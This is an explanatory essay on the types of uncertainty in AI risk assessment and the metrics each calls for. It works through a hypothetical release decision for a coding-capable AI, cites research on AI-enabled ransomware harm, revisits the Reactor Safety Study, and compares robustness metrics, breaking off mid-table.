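# Types of uncertainty in AI risk assessment and the metrics they call for

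## What a risk assessment leaves uncertain

A risk assessment of an AI system is a judgement of what harm the system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. It is meant to inform a decision, usually whether to release the system and with what restrictions. Engineers have long made such judgements about reactors and aircraft. The practice is newer for the most capable AI systems, and assessors have little evidence to use because the systems are new, they change quickly, and their developers have no design that shows how they will behave.

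A risk assessment can be uncertain for four reasons. Evidence may be missing. Defensible ways of calculating the risk may give different answers. The harms and benefits may be hard to measure on a common scale. And the institutions that judge the risk (the developer, an outside evaluator, a government agency) may reach different conclusions. More testing helps a lot with some of these problems and hardly at all with others, so the distinction matters when choosing what to measure. Analysts also disagree about how to handle uncertainty. Some would state every uncertainty as a probability, some would look for choices that work acceptably across many scenarios, and some would argue for confidence in a system's safety and leave a margin for error.

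### From a threat to a release decision

A hypothetical developer has trained an AI system that is unusually good with code and must decide whether to release it to the public. The worry is that criminals will use it for cyberattacks.

The developer begins with a threat model, a description of who might do harm with the system, by what steps and to whom. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, sketch a simple one that will do here. Criminal groups with moderate resources attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They use AI to collect email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. Each step now takes less skill and less time, so attacks may become both more frequent and more successful. (In cybersecurity "threat modelling" originally meant something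 else, namely listing the threats *to* a system. In AI the system is sometimes the source of the threat, and the two usages are easy to mix up.)

The developer next tests the system on 100 intrusion tasks, such as breaking into a mock company network, and it solves 40. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability score like this is an input to a risk model, and that the model's output has to be in units of harm and likelihood. The score alone doesn't measure risk because it leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they pick and how a break-in causes damage.

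So the developer needs a risk model, which for Touzet and colleagues has two parts: a scenario that lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and an estimate of how likely and how severe the result is. A crude version for the invented case is

extra harm per year = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × L

where N is the number of attacks that criminals attempt in a year, p is the share that succeed and L is the average loss from a success. The subscript 0 stands for the world without the release and 1 for the world with it. Say that criminals now attempt 10,000 attacks a year on firms of this kind, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs $100,000. That makes 200 successful attacks and $20 million in losses. The developer's analyst looks at the 40 solved tasks and judges that release would push attempts up to 12,000 and the success rate up to 3%, which makes 360 successful attacks and $36 million.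 The estimated harm from release is therefore $16 million a year.

The developer compares this estimate with a risk threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator requires action. If the developer has set its threshold at $25 million a year in extra losses, the estimate falls below it and the developer releases the system.

In practice, developers mostly skip the explicit harm estimate. Ziosi and colleagues describe frontier AI companies as currently relying on capability thresholds, where a test result directly triggers safeguards or a halt. The uncertainty about harm remains, because whoever sets the threshold at "50 tasks out of 100" has still guessed how much damage a system at that level would do, but hasn't written the guess down where others could dispute it.

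### Where the doubt gets in

The score of 40 leaves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance variation and would remain even with more knowledge. If the developer ran the same test tomorrow, the system might solve 37 tasks or 44. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more evidence could in principle reduce. For example, perhaps nobody has tried the system with better tools, or with ten attempts at each task instead of one, and perhaps nobody has a good count of the attacks that criminals attempt today.

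In *Defining Uncertainty*, a paper on how analysts should report uncertainty to policymakers, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) use a coin to explain the difference between uncertainty due to chance and epistemic uncertainty, which is due to lack of knowledge. Someone who throws a fair coin knows that heads will come up about half the time but cannot predict the next throw. If the coin is not fair, they may also be uncertain about how often heads comes up, and that uncertainty is epistemic. Walker and colleagues say that confusing the two is a common mistake, but admit that they can be hard to tell apart in practice. Whether they can be cleanly separated in AI testing is disputed.

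Touzet and colleagues think most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the systems, and training produces an internal structure that no engineer specified. They expect this to remain the case as long as developers keep building systems the way they do now. Walker and colleagues point out that new knowledge can also increase uncertainty, by revealing that a process is more complex than anyone had thought. For example, our developer might run a longer test and see the system break in by a route that no task designer had imagined, which would make the existing list of routes look much less complete.

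**Model spread.** Suppose two more analysts work on the case, and both accept the score of 40. One thinks the slow work of extorting and laundering money limits ransomware gangs, and that the system hardly speeds it up. On this view, attempts stay at 10,000, the share that end in a loss rises slightly to 2.3%, and release adds $3 million a year in losses. The other thinks cheap phishing and malware will attract new gangs. On that view, attempts triple to 30,000, 3% of them end in a loss, and release adds $70 million a year.

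All three calculations are defensible, and their results fall on both sides of the $25 million threshold. Model spread is the range of answers that different defensible analytic models give for one quantity. Another thousand intrusion tasks would make the score more precise but do little to settle the disagreement about gangs. Touzet and colleagues name these two problems estimation error and approximation error. *Estimation error* comes from inferring something about a large population from a limited sample, and more data typically reduces it. *Approximation error* is the gap between the real process and a simplified representation of it. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship will have that gap however much data is collected. In their phishing example, a naive model treats each attack as an independent draw with the same odds. It ignores what attackers learn from failed attempts,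 so it understates the chance that one eventually gets in.

**Value uncertainty** is doubt or dispute about how much outcomes matter relative to one another, and a perfect forecast would not settle it. Suppose everybody accepts the $16 million estimate and the 160 extra successful attacks behind it. A few of those attacks will hit clinics, where treatment stops for a day. The same system also helps small firms find and fix flaws before criminals reach them, and it makes ordinary software cheaper to write. People could still disagree about how many early fixes make up for a postponed operation, and about whether it matters that the patients never agreed to bear the risk. Such disagreements get harder to resolve when an assessment covers more kinds of outcome. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses, physical harm, erosion of trust and violations of rights among the risks of frontier AI,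 and observe that these may seem incommensurable when someone tries to add them up.

**Institutional disagreement** means that developers, outside evaluators, governments or expert panels reach different conclusions about the same risk. Suppose the developer concludes that release is acceptable. An outside evaluator, who allowed the system more attempts at each task and finds the story about new gangs more convincing, concludes that it is not. A government agency has incident reports that neither of them has seen, and it reaches a third conclusion. The public may see only "acceptable" from one body and "unacceptable" from another, which can make it hard to tell what they disagree about.

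### Location, level and nature

Walker and colleagues sort uncertainties more finely. They define uncertainty as any departure from the unachievable ideal of complete determinism and classify each instance along three dimensions.

*Location* is where in the analysis the uncertainty arises. It may be in the context, meaning the boundary of the problem, such as whether the assessment covers attacks on clinics or only on firms. It may be in the model, either in its structure (whether new gangs enter) or in its technical execution (whether the spreadsheet has a bug). It may also be in the inputs, such as data on present attacks and outside forces like how fast firms patch their software, or in the parameters, such as the $100,000 average loss. Uncertainty from all these locations accumulates in the outcome, here the $16 million.

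*Level* is how far the uncertainty lies from full knowledge. Between determinism at one end and total ignorance at the other, the scheme has three stages:

- Statistical uncertainty is any that an analyst can describe adequately in statistical terms, like the movement of the test score from run to run.
- Scenario uncertainty covers cases where an analyst can list plausible outcomes but understands the mechanisms too poorly to give each a probability. The arrival of new gangs might be one.
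- Recognised ignorance is knowing that the basis even for scenarios is weak. What happens when thousands of copies of such systems attack and defend networks at the same time probably belongs here.

The authors also warn that focusing only on statistical uncertainty assumes that the model describes the phenomenon reasonably well and that the data represent the circumstances in which people will use the model. This warning is quite relevant to AI testing, because a narrow interval around a test score gives little useful information if either assumption fails.

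*Nature* is whether the uncertainty is epistemic or comes from inherent variability, their term for what this section has called aleatoric uncertainty. They define variability broadly, to include human behaviour, the dynamics of societies and technological surprise, though the last of these might reasonably be classed as lack of knowledge.

Together, the dimensions form an uncertainty matrix, with locations as rows and levels and natures as columns. One quantity can occupy several cells. For example, the number of attacks next year is uncertain partly because of chance and partly because records are poor, and the part that depends on new gangs is scenario uncertainty. Walker and colleagues proposed the matrix as a checklist and left its application to real cases for later work.

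The scheme deliberately omits policymakers' uncertainty about how to value the outcomes, which is a large gap for a release decision. It covers only the "modellers' view", meaning the uncertainty in an analysis and its conclusions. It therefore handles missing evidence and model spread in detail but has no row for the postponed operation. Values enter only through context, where somebody chooses what to count.

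### Deep uncertainty

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the research institute RAND, gave a definition of deep uncertainty that does include values. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the conceptual models that relate the main driving forces, the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models, and how to value alternative outcomes. RAND's overview of the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, now refers to "experts or stakeholders" who do not know or cannot agree, which clearly can include people who would bear the risk without having a say in the release.

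People can be unsure of, or disagree about, the models, the probabilities or the values in a risk assessment. That makes six combinations, which can be regrouped into the four kinds of uncertainty in the release case. Not knowing the probabilities is mostly missing evidence, because nobody has counted the attacks. Not knowing the right model produces model spread. Value uncertainty covers both doubt and disagreement about values, because a developer unsure how to weigh patients against software prices faces much the same problem as two groups that weigh them differently. Institutional disagreement occurs when institutions with a role in judging the risk cannot agree, whether about models, probabilities or values.

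These types of uncertainty match the definition of deep uncertainty only loosely, though. Missing evidence often isn't deep uncertainty. If another week of testing would settle how the system performs with better tools, ordinary statistics can handle it. Chance variation with known odds falls outside the definition. Model spread doesn't require disagreement, since one analyst can produce it by using three models. The spread can also be narrow when analysts know little. Walker and colleagues note that perhaps none of the proposed models represents the real system adequately, in which case the truth may lie outside the range of $3 million to $70 million.

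Institutional disagreement consists largely of the other three types of uncertainty, but it deserves separate treatment because institutions can also differ over matters that the definition does not name, such as who carries the burden of proof. Given the same $16 million figure, one agency may want the developer to show that release is safe, while another will act only on evidence of danger. Agreement does not prove knowledge either, since the developer and the evaluator may have arrived at the same figure by copying the same count of attacks.

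### Two meanings of "spread across models"

The word "model" is ambiguous here because it can mean an analyst's calculation or a trained AI system. The range from $3 million to $70 million is a spread across analytic models, since it comes from three calculations of the same quantity for one AI system. Suppose instead that an evaluator gives the same 100 tasks to five AI systems from different developers, and they solve 12, 25, 40, 58 and 71. People would also call this a spread across models, but every score could be exactly right. The spread would then reflect differences between the systems and need not imply uncertainty about any of them.

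The range from 12 to 71 reflects differences between AI systems, so it is not a margin of error for the system that scored 40. Even if five systems had nearly identical scores, that would not show whether the developer's harm estimate is sound, because all five scores might feed into the same wrong model of how gangs behave. Below, "model spread" refers only to analytic models, and "spread across AI systems" refers to differences between the systems themselves.

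### Objective, estimand and metric

A number can also mislead because nobody has specified what it measures. An evaluation objective is the question an evaluation should answer for a decision. An estimand is the exact quantity a measurement should estimate. A metric is the number or rating the evaluator calculates to answer the evaluation's question.

In the release case, the objective might be to determine whether the system would give moderately skilled criminals substantial help in breaking into small firms. Several estimands could serve this objective. One is the probability that the system, working alone with standard tools and one attempt, solves a typical intrusion task. Another is the same probability with ten attempts. A third is how much higher the success rate is for a moderately skilled person with the system than for a similar person without it. These could easily have very different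 values, and the available metric, 40 tasks solved out of 100, is at most an estimate of the first.

The uncertainty in a test score depends on which tasks the score is meant to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, addresses this problem. As ExecutiveGov summarises the framework, *benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 intrusion tasks. If the developer cares only about those 100 tasks, the remaining uncertainty is how much the score would change on a rerun. If the tasks are a random sample of all the intrusions a gang might attempt, sampling error alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 30% to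 50% for the model's success rate across all of them.

The metric can be a category, such as "moderate", instead of a number. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates as a score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. A rating of "moderate" needs an estimand as much as a percentage does, but it is easier to publish the rating without specifying its estimand.

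Each kind of uncertainty puts a different question to the evaluator, who has to settle on that question before choosing a metric.

| Kind of uncertainty | In the release case | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The system solved 40 of 100 tasks, once, with ordinary tools | What is still unknown, and could a feasible test find it out before the decision? |
| Model spread | Release adds $3 million, $16 million or $70 million a year | How much does the answer depend on the choice of analytic model, and does the decision depend on it too? |
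| Value uncertainty | Postponed operations against flaws fixed early | Which outcomes is someone trading against which, and whose weighting counts? |
| Institutional disagreement | The developer finds the risk acceptable, the evaluator does not | Do they differ over evidence, models, values or the standard of proof? |

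## The view that every uncertainty should be stated as a probability

The simplest way to handle all this uncertainty is to turn it into probabilities. An analyst who doesn't know whether new gangs will take up ransomware, or how an AI system would perform with better tools, assigns a probability to each possibility and calculates from there. These subjective probabilities express how strongly someone believes something given their evidence, and they don't require a long run of similar cases. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that risk scientists often recommend them for epistemic uncertainty, because frequencies in a sample cannot express a general lack of knowledge. People who reason this way are called Bayesians, after Bayes' rule, which they use to revise probabilities in light of new evidence.

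### A decision implies odds

Suppose that releasing an AI system gains 10 if its hacking ability is below some danger level and loses 90 if it is above. (The units could be millions of dollars.) Withholding the system gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the system is above the danger level, then

value of release = 10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p

This equals zero when p is 0.10. A developer who releases has therefore acted as if p were below 0.10, and one who withholds has acted as if it were above, even if they say "we can't put a number on this." The decision doesn't reveal a more exact figure.

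A betting argument also supports making the numbers obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives 0.08 to "above" and 0.80 to "below" should be willing to sell two tickets, one for 8 cents and one for 80 cents, each paying a dollar if its outcome occurs. One of the tickets has to pay, so the seller takes in 88 cents and hands over a dollar whatever happens. Sensible people may generally refuse to bet, as a critic could point out, but the developer can't, because withholding the system is also a bet.

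An analyst calculates expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. If release has a probability p of causing a loss of 90 and otherwise brings a gain of 10, then at p = 0.08 the expected loss is 0.08 × 90 = 7.2 and the expected gain is 0.92 × 10 = 9.2, so release has an expected net gain of 2.0.

The 0.08 can combine very different kinds of evidence. Test scores, incident reports and an expert's hunch about gangs have no common unit, but each can raise or lower the same probability. Suppose outside testers now find a way to make the system write working malware, and that they would be three times as likely to find one in a system above the danger level as in one below it. Bayes' rule triples the odds of 8 to 92, giving 24 to 92, or a probability of about 0.21. The expected loss from release is now about 10.7.

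### Scoring the forecaster

People can check stated probabilities against events, which they can't do with a word like "moderate". The usual tool is a scoring rule, a formula that penalises a forecast according to what happened. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they really believe. An analyst who believes 0.08 and reports it expects a penalty of 0.08 × 0.92² + 0.92 × 0.08², or 0.0736. Reporting 0.20 raises this to 0.088, and reporting zero raises it to 0.08. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome instead of its square, the same analyst would expect a penalty of 0.147 for reporting honestly and only 0.08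 for reporting zero. Scoring risk analysts that way would give them an incentive to report small risks as zero.

Scoring works best when there are many forecasts and the answers arrive soon. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 0.08 was a good estimate, and waiting for a long series of catastrophes would be unacceptable. In practice, forecasters would have to build their track record on related questions, such as how many intrusion tasks the next system will solve, and the developer would have to assume, perhaps wrongly, that their skill carries over to rare harms.

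### What it is worth to find out

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning a given fact before deciding. In the earlier release decision at p = 0.08, a developer who could find out for certain whether the system is above the danger level would release in the 92% of cases where release gains 10, and withhold in the rest. The expected gain would be 9.2, compared with 2.0 for releasing now, so perfect information is worth 7.2. That is the most any test of this system could be worth to this decision.

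Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test flags 80% of systems above the danger level and mistakenly flags 10% of those below it. If the developer releases only when the test raises no flag, its expected payoff is 0.828 × 10 − 0.016 × 90 = 6.84, so the test is worth 4.84, minus the cost of the test and the delay. If a poorer test flags 12% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, a flag raises p only to about 0.094. The developer would release anyway, so the test is worth nothing here.

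On this view, the evaluator should look for facts that could move the probability across 0.10. A more precise score doesn't help if every score in the likely range leads to the same decision.

### What an interval adds

An analyst who doesn't want to commit to 0.08 may say that p lies between 0.02 and 0.20, which is an interval probability. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that an AI system produces inaccurate information at 25% to 50%. They take this to mean that the evaluator believes inaccurate output is at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as heads in one flip.

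Across the interval from 0.02 to 0.20, the value of release falls from 8.0 to −10. Expected loss therefore can't determine whether to release unless somebody says how plausible the different parts of the interval are.

A strict Bayesian would assign a probability to the doubt behind the interval and then average. Suppose the interval comes from doubt about whether criminals can cheaply retrain the system to bring out skills that the tests missed. If they can, p is 0.20, and if they can't, p is 0.02. The developer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that they can. The average is (1/3) × 0.20 + (2/3) × 0.02 = 0.08, so release is worth 2.0, as before. If the developer has to choose today, the interval makes no difference to the choice.

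The source of the uncertainty does matter if the developer can wait. Suppose a study could settle the retraining question. The developer would then release if the answer were 0.02, for a gain of 8.0, and withhold if it were 0.20. The average gain would be (2/3) × 8.0 = 5.33, which is 3.33 more than deciding without the study. The same study would be worth nothing to a developer who is also at 0.08 but has good reason to think that retraining makes no difference. Two people can therefore hold the same probability and rightly make different decisions about whether to keep testing, and a report that gives only "0.08" leaves out the reason.

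Wilson and colleagues also want assessors to describe the knowledge behind a probability and grade it as strong, moderate or weak. The grade applies to the evidence, not the quality of the work, since even a careful assessment of a new technology may have only weak knowledge to use. Current practice falls short of this. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could quantify probabilistic uncertainty, and that 75% of the time researchers reported results with no estimate of variability.

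### A risk model for cyber misuse

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues apply this approach. They work with Touzet and colleagues and try to carry the calculation from capability scores through to harm.

They began by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack. They dropped combinations that were unrealistic or redundant, or in which they expected AI to help very little, and favoured attacks that already happen often. Nine scenarios remained, from an amateur who redirects invoices by phishing to a state that spies with malware. For simplicity, they measured all harm in dollars, though they note that attacks on critical infrastructure can also kill people.

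In each scenario, the annual harm is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. For ransomware gangs of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized firms, the estimate without AI is

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 crews that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attack firms of this kind, that 40% of what's left both steal and encrypt the victim's data, and that 29% of the remainder break in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 for the number of attempts, and the researchers settled on 200 because they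 trusted the lowest figure most. Using 350 instead would make the total 75% higher. The 0.064 is the product of the probabilities of success at each step of the attack (getting in, gaining administrator rights, stealing the data and so on), because the model counts an attack as successful only if every step succeeds.

The researchers then estimated how AI changes these factors. They measured AI capability by the hardest task a system can complete on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench (40 competition puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). They compared three levels of capability. At the baseline, attackers get no real help from AI. The middle level is the state of the art as of October 2025, when the best systems they considered solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. At the saturated level, a system can solve everything in both.

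No data connect a puzzle score to the number of ransomware gangs, so the team asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of task difficulty, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, so the team did this only for ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model simulate five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

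Monte Carlo simulation turns these estimates into a distribution of total harm. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. For the figures below, it repeats this 100,000 times. Because all the factors in a draw come from the same expert, a pessimist's high estimates stay together. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, which is one of several ways to pool opinions.

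In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and a good deal higher still at saturation. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimate fell. The simulated experts had argued that current AI would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found that overconfidence about the range also contributed to the drop. Where the baseline range had a long upper tail, the language model often gave a much narrower and more symmetrical one, and losing the long tail lowered the average.

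For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' answers give the following totals per year. The last column is the 95th percentile divided by the 5th.

| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art, October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1,749 million | 199 |
| Benchmarks saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2,910 million | 96 |

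Murray and colleagues report that variance grows with AI capability almost uniformly across the scenarios. The table shows this in dollars, with the gap between the percentiles widening from about $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. But the ratio between the percentiles falls by half, so these estimates become less uncertain in proportional terms. A government that has to cover losses in dollars would care about the gap, while someone who wants to know how many times too high or too low an estimate might be would care about the ratio.

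The human experts were less certain than the simulated ones. The tails of their distributions got heavier as capability rose, even after rescaling to a common width, while the simulated experts showed no clear pattern. The humans also expected AI to increase total harm much more, in some cases by over ten times as much. The table's ranges are therefore probably too narrow to represent what human specialists believe. They also describe uncertainty about *average* annual harm, so an unusually bad year could exceed the 95th percentile even if the average were well below it.

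To find out which factors cause the uncertainty, Murray and colleagues used a sensitivity index called Borgonovo's delta. The idea is to fix one factor, say the number of gangs, at a particular value and see how much the whole distribution of total harm changes. In symbols,

δ = ½ × E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | x) | dy ]

where f(y) is the distribution of total harm, f(y | x) is the distribution once the factor is fixed at x, and E averages over the values x might take. A delta of 0 means that knowing the factor would make no difference to the distribution. They found that no single factor explained the spread and that all four contributed about equally, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped that one good study of ransomware gangs would clear things up. A high delta still isn't the same as a high value of information, though. Learning a factor might narrow the distribution a lot and never change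 what the developer does.

The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The model leaves out how defenders will respond, entirely new kinds of attack, and safeguards that might stop criminals from using the AI at all. The team hopes that experts who disagree with the total can point to the figure they disagree with. That seems reasonable, since a reader who thinks 200 attempts is absurd can change it and see how the $102 million changes.

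### Probabilistic risk assessment with missing data

Murray and colleagues had crime statistics to start from, but there is no record of many of the harms people worry about with AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a method for such cases in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and severe each is. Nuclear engineers, for example, use it to calculate the probability of the sequences that would damage a reactor core.

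That calculation often depends on knowing how frequently pumps and valves fail. An AI system has no such parts, and it may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start from a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. Assessors use the taxonomy to look for hazards, then trace how each might lead to harm in society.

When data are missing, assessors using the method break the scenario into parts that are easier to judge and compare each part with reference examples on a scale. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of inventing a precise probability. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice so that a reader can trace an estimate to its source. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

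Bands suggest less false precision than exact figures, but the range of uncertainty widens quickly when assessors multiply them. Suppose an accident has a yearly probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The expected loss is then anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million a year. Where one band ends and the next begins can also determine a decision. In the release example, a band from 0.01 to 0.10 would favour release and the next one, from 0.10 to 1, would favour withholding. An analyst who believes the probability is close to 0.10 effectively makes the decision by choosing a band. For risks that nobody has foreseen, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend ample buffer in the assessed risk, which implies that some of what could go wrong never receives a probability of its own.

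### The Reactor Safety Study

Critics of this approach say that it produces false precision, meaning numbers that look more exact than the evidence allows. The classic case is nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), carried out by a team under Norman Rasmussen, estimated the risk of accidents at American commercial reactors. It was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment.

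A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to the NRC's summary, the group could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that their error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The group also complained that the study's reasoning was hard to follow and that its staff had evaded some good criticisms. Lewis distinguished the size of the risk from the uncertainty about it. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, he said that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, and he praised their methodology. The NRC nevertheless stopped treating the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, according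 to a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group.

Even the study's defenders conceded much of this point. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written for EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, compared the Lewis findings with earlier reviews. It concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

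Error bounds that are too narrow do harm even when the central estimate is right, because they make further investigation look worthless. Suppose the developer in the release example reports an interval of 0.07 to 0.09 when the evidence supports only 0.02 to 0.20. The whole reported interval lies below 0.10, so the developer sees no value in the retraining study and releases without it. With the wider interval, the study was worth 3.33.

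A Bayesian can accept all of this and reply that Rasmussen's team used probability badly, and that the remedy is to use it better. Nuclear engineers largely took that approach. The NRC's later study of five plants, NUREG-1150, carried experts' uncertainty through its calculations and reported distributions of risk as well as central values. It also received much more scrutiny. According to the NRC, the report changed substantially before a second version appeared in 1989, and that version then had two peer reviews, one sponsored by the American Nuclear Society.

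This is a good reply to the complaint about reporting, but a full distribution can still be too narrow. It includes only the uncertainty that experts admit to, and it leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Murray and colleagues have some evidence on the first problem. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's ought to give a wide range, so they measured, for each of their nine specialists, the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some specialists widened their ranges when they were far from the average and others hardly did. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the group was right. The reactor engineers could at least check their estimates against failure records for many of their components, but nobody has similar records for the effect of a benchmark score on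 the number of ransomware gangs.

Industries with long experience of probabilistic methods don't rely on them alone. The NRC now combines calculated probabilities with qualitative engineering judgement when it regulates reactors. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all use probabilities for the broad range of risks but add fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable.

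## The view that some uncertainties call for robustness instead of a forecast

In the retraining example, the developer put the chance that criminals can cheaply retrain the system at one in three, got an average probability of danger of 0.08, and released the system. A colleague who puts the chance at one in two gets an average of 0.11 and withholds it. If neither has evidence for one figure over the other, putting a probability on retraining hasn't helped much, because they now disagree about the probability. An alternative is to look for a *robust* option, one that does acceptably well whether or not criminals can retrain the system.

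People who prefer robustness can accept that a developer who releases is acting as if the probability were below 0.10. They reply that this gives neither the developer nor outsiders a reason to believe that it is. Under deep uncertainty, many probability distributions fit the evidence, and some favour release while others favour withholding. Yet people who would never agree on a distribution might still agree on a decision if each can check that the option does tolerably under their own assumptions. This is probably the best argument for robustness, because it offers a way to reach a decision when further argument about probabilities does not.

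RAND calls the usual method "predict-then-act" because analysts need a forecast before they can recommend anything. It blames this method for overconfidence among experts and distrust among the public.

### Running the analysis backward

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method called robust decision making. Analysts start with an option and work backward to the conditions in which it would fail, instead of looking for the most likely future and then the best option for it.

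The parties first agree on which options and outcomes to examine and on a plausible range for each uncertain factor. A computer then runs every option through thousands of combinations of values for those factors. The analysts look for what the bad results have in common, change the option to address it, and repeat the process.

In the crude ransomware model from the release case, for example, each successful attack costs $100,000, so release exceeds the $25 million threshold if successful attacks rise from the present 200 a year to more than 450. If 3% of attempts succeed, that takes more than 15,000 attempts. Only one of the three analysts expected more than that, with an estimate of 30,000. The developer no longer has to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right, but must find out what could push attempts past 15,000 and whether a more limited release would prevent it. An evaluator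 could help by testing, for example, whether the system lets people with no hacking experience run an attack from start to finish.

If the tests can't settle this in advance, the plan can include a *signpost*, an observable event that triggers a change of plan. The developer might give access only to vetted security firms at first, count attacks every month, and widen access only while the yearly rate stays below 13,000. This doesn't work for decisions that can't be reversed, such as publishing a system's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

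Thousands of runs are too many to search for failures by eye. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, mentions the Patient Rule Induction Method, an algorithm that isolates clusters of scenarios where a policy fails. The proposal compares the process to preparing for a game of Othello. A player who plans around the opponent's most likely sequence of moves has to improvise as soon as the opponent does something else. Another player tests a simple rule of play on a few billion games and finds that it does all right in general but badly in the endgame, so that player can start with the rule and prepare a different approach for the endgame.

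### Scoring options across scenarios

To compare how robust options are, an analyst needs a robustness metric, a number that summarises how well an option performs across many scenarios. Suppose the developer can release the system to everyone, release it in stages, or hold it back. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, depend on who makes better use of the system.

| Option | Defenders gain most | Roughly even | Attackers gain most |
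|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 120 | 30 | −60 |
| Staged release | 70 | 30 | −20 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks the calculation of such metrics into three transformations. The analyst first keeps each payoff as it is, converts it to a regret, or classifies it as acceptable or not acceptable. The analyst then selects which scenarios to count, such as only the worst one or all of them. Finally, the analyst combines the remaining values into one number, for instance by taking their mean.

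Write f(x, s) for the payoff of option x in scenario s. The main metrics are then:

- *Maximin* scores an option by its worst payoff, min f(x, s). The developer picks the option with the highest score.
- *Laplace's principle of insufficient reason* takes the plain average, (1/n) × Σ f(x, s), as if all n scenarios were equally likely.
- *Hurwicz's rule* mixes the best and worst payoffs: α × max f(x, s) + (1 − α) × min f(x, s). The developer chooses α, from 0 for complete pessimism to 1 for complete optimism.
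- *Minimax regret* uses regret, the loss from a choice compared with the best choice for the scenario that occurs. In symbols, r(x, s) = max f(z, s) − f(x, s), where z ranges over all the options. The developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.
- *Satisficing* metrics count the scenarios in which an option is good enough. If t is the lowest acceptable payoff, the score is the share of scenarios in which f(x, s) ≥ t. This version is known as Starr's domain criterion.

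If defenders gain most, the best choice is release, so staged release has a regret of 50 and holding has a regret of 120. If attackers gain most, the best choice is holding, so release has a regret of 60 and staged release has a regret of 20. The table below gives all the scores, with the best in bold.

| Metric | Payoffs become | Scenarios used | Combined by | Release | Staged | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
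| Maximin | unchanged | worst | – | −60 | −20 | **0** |
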